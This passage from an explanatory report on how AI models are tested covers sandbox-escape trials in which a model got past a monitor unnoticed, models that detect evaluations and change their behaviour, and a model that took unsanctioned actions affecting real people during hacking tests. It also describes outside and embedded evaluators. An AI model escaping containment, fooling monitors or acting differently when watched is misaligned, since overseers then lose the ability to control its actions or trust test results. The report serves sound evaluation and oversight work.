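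In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards, so these rates don't describe the public product's behaviour. The results suggest that anyone who sees only a model's outward behaviour, as outside testers usually do, will miss more than they used to.

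### Models that suspect a test

A frontier model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software specifically to recognise an emissions test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

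Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it, by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. An AI judge scored each transcript out of ten, and a score of six or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice.

| Model | Audit transcripts with a score of six or more |
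|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that these figures leave out what a reader most needs to know. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This is a fair criticism. A model that becomes slightly more polite when it suspects a test is much less of a problem than one that refuses a request it would otherwise grant.

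One incident shows how hard it is to interpret improved test results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's tests of hacking skills. Newer models behaved better when researchers investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. They could not settle the question even with far more access than a journalist would have.

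AISI found that two earlier Claude models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

The obvious danger in testing for a prohibited capability is a false negative, in which the model refuses the tester but helps an ordinary user. The opposite error is also possible, since a model might be more willing to produce something if it treats the situation as fictional. Either error would distort an estimate of how often ordinary users get the function.

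Tests work better when models can't easily tell them from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether models could distinguish simulated work inside an AI company from real use. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* describes an AISI set-up that copied the coding tool Claude Code so closely that models barely beat chance at telling its records from real ones. Any remaining suspicion came from the task itself. Outside testers have an advantage because they can use the real product. A request to tidy up staff meeting notes and add how everyone felt probably looks more natural than an elaborate story about a rogue laboratory.

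Testers can also measure the effect, for example by sending the same 100 requests from two separate accounts, once as ordinary office messages and once in the bare style of an exam question. If the product granted 30 of the office messages and 12 of the exam-style ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 300 studies. The gap might come from the wording rather than from the product detecting a test, but either way the exam-style result would be a poor estimate of how often the product grants customers' requests.

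### Open-weight models are easy to examine and hard to recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computer. Investigators can then use all the methods that closed models rule out, such as training the model further, adding noise and measuring its internal activity. They can also send as many requests as the computer can handle, without losing an account. Another team can repeat the work on the same model years later, which is impossible with a service that changes every few weeks.

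These tests show what the published model can do. A company that builds a product on it may have added filters or trained its copy further. Statistical comparisons of answers can help establish whether a commercial service runs the published version, but the investigator still needs to test the product.

Copies of an open model remain available after its release, which helps investigators but makes a ban hard to enforce. The developer of a closed model can withdraw a capability from all of its customers in an hour. If the model is open, the developer can release a version without the capability and delete the old files from its website, but people who downloaded the original can still use it, share it and remove its safeguards. Alibaba, for example, could hardly have withdrawn Qwen from the nudification sites that appeared to use it.

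An authority can still act against the companies that offer the function and ask hosting sites to remove the files, which makes the capability less convenient to get. An authority checking a closed model has to find out whether the company removed the capability. This is usually easy to determine for an open model, and the harder work is finding the products that use it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

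An outside tester can learn almost nothing about a model that never leaves the company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It notes that outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. According to Apollo Research, tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the one involving the AI-hosting site Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

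Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

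OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a non-profit, in unusual detail. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, read the models' raw reasoning, and see selected internal evaluations. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

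Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which a team looks for signs that models are undermining attempts to align or control them.

| | Outside tester | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | What a customer gets | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | A few models, raw reasoning, selected evaluations | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |
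| How long | Until the company closes the accounts | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Who chooses them | Nobody | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI |
| What they may publish | Anything lawful | Their findings, minus required redactions | Their findings, minus redactions and anything about internal-only models | Public reports, including the limits on their work |

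Transluce's researchers may test models that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish the results. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

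METR embedded the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (METR, 2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low. But they found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. They based this partly on data that no outsider could have obtained, and they disagreed with Anthropic publicly.

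However, readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories for redaction. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern.

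METR's value as an outside check on Anthropic is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because the law requires banks to admit their examiners. The European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models is closer to that of bank regulators.

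None of these assessments was designed to find a capability that a law prohibits. METR studied how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. An embedded evaluator could in principle answer questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a company deleted a function or only disabled it, which customers still have it, and whether the company treats suspected testers differently. But the company would first have to sign an agreement that covers those questions.

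Outside testers don't need the company's agreement, so they can test the product without warning and see what customers receive, including in parts of the product that the company forgot to mention to its evaluators. They can publish the evidence along with the conclusion, which lets a competitor, a regulator or a sceptical reader repeat the test. Outside testing is usually the better way to find an ordinary consumer function, and it is far cheaper. But only an embedded evaluator has a realistic chance of finding an ability that the company keeps behind safeguards or uses only internally.

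Embedded teams and unannounced accounts can also be used to check each other's findings. If an embedded team reports that a company has switched off a function for every customer, testers can use a few dozen unannounced accounts to check whether that is true of the released product. If the function still works on those accounts, the team can search the logs and configuration files to see who else had it.
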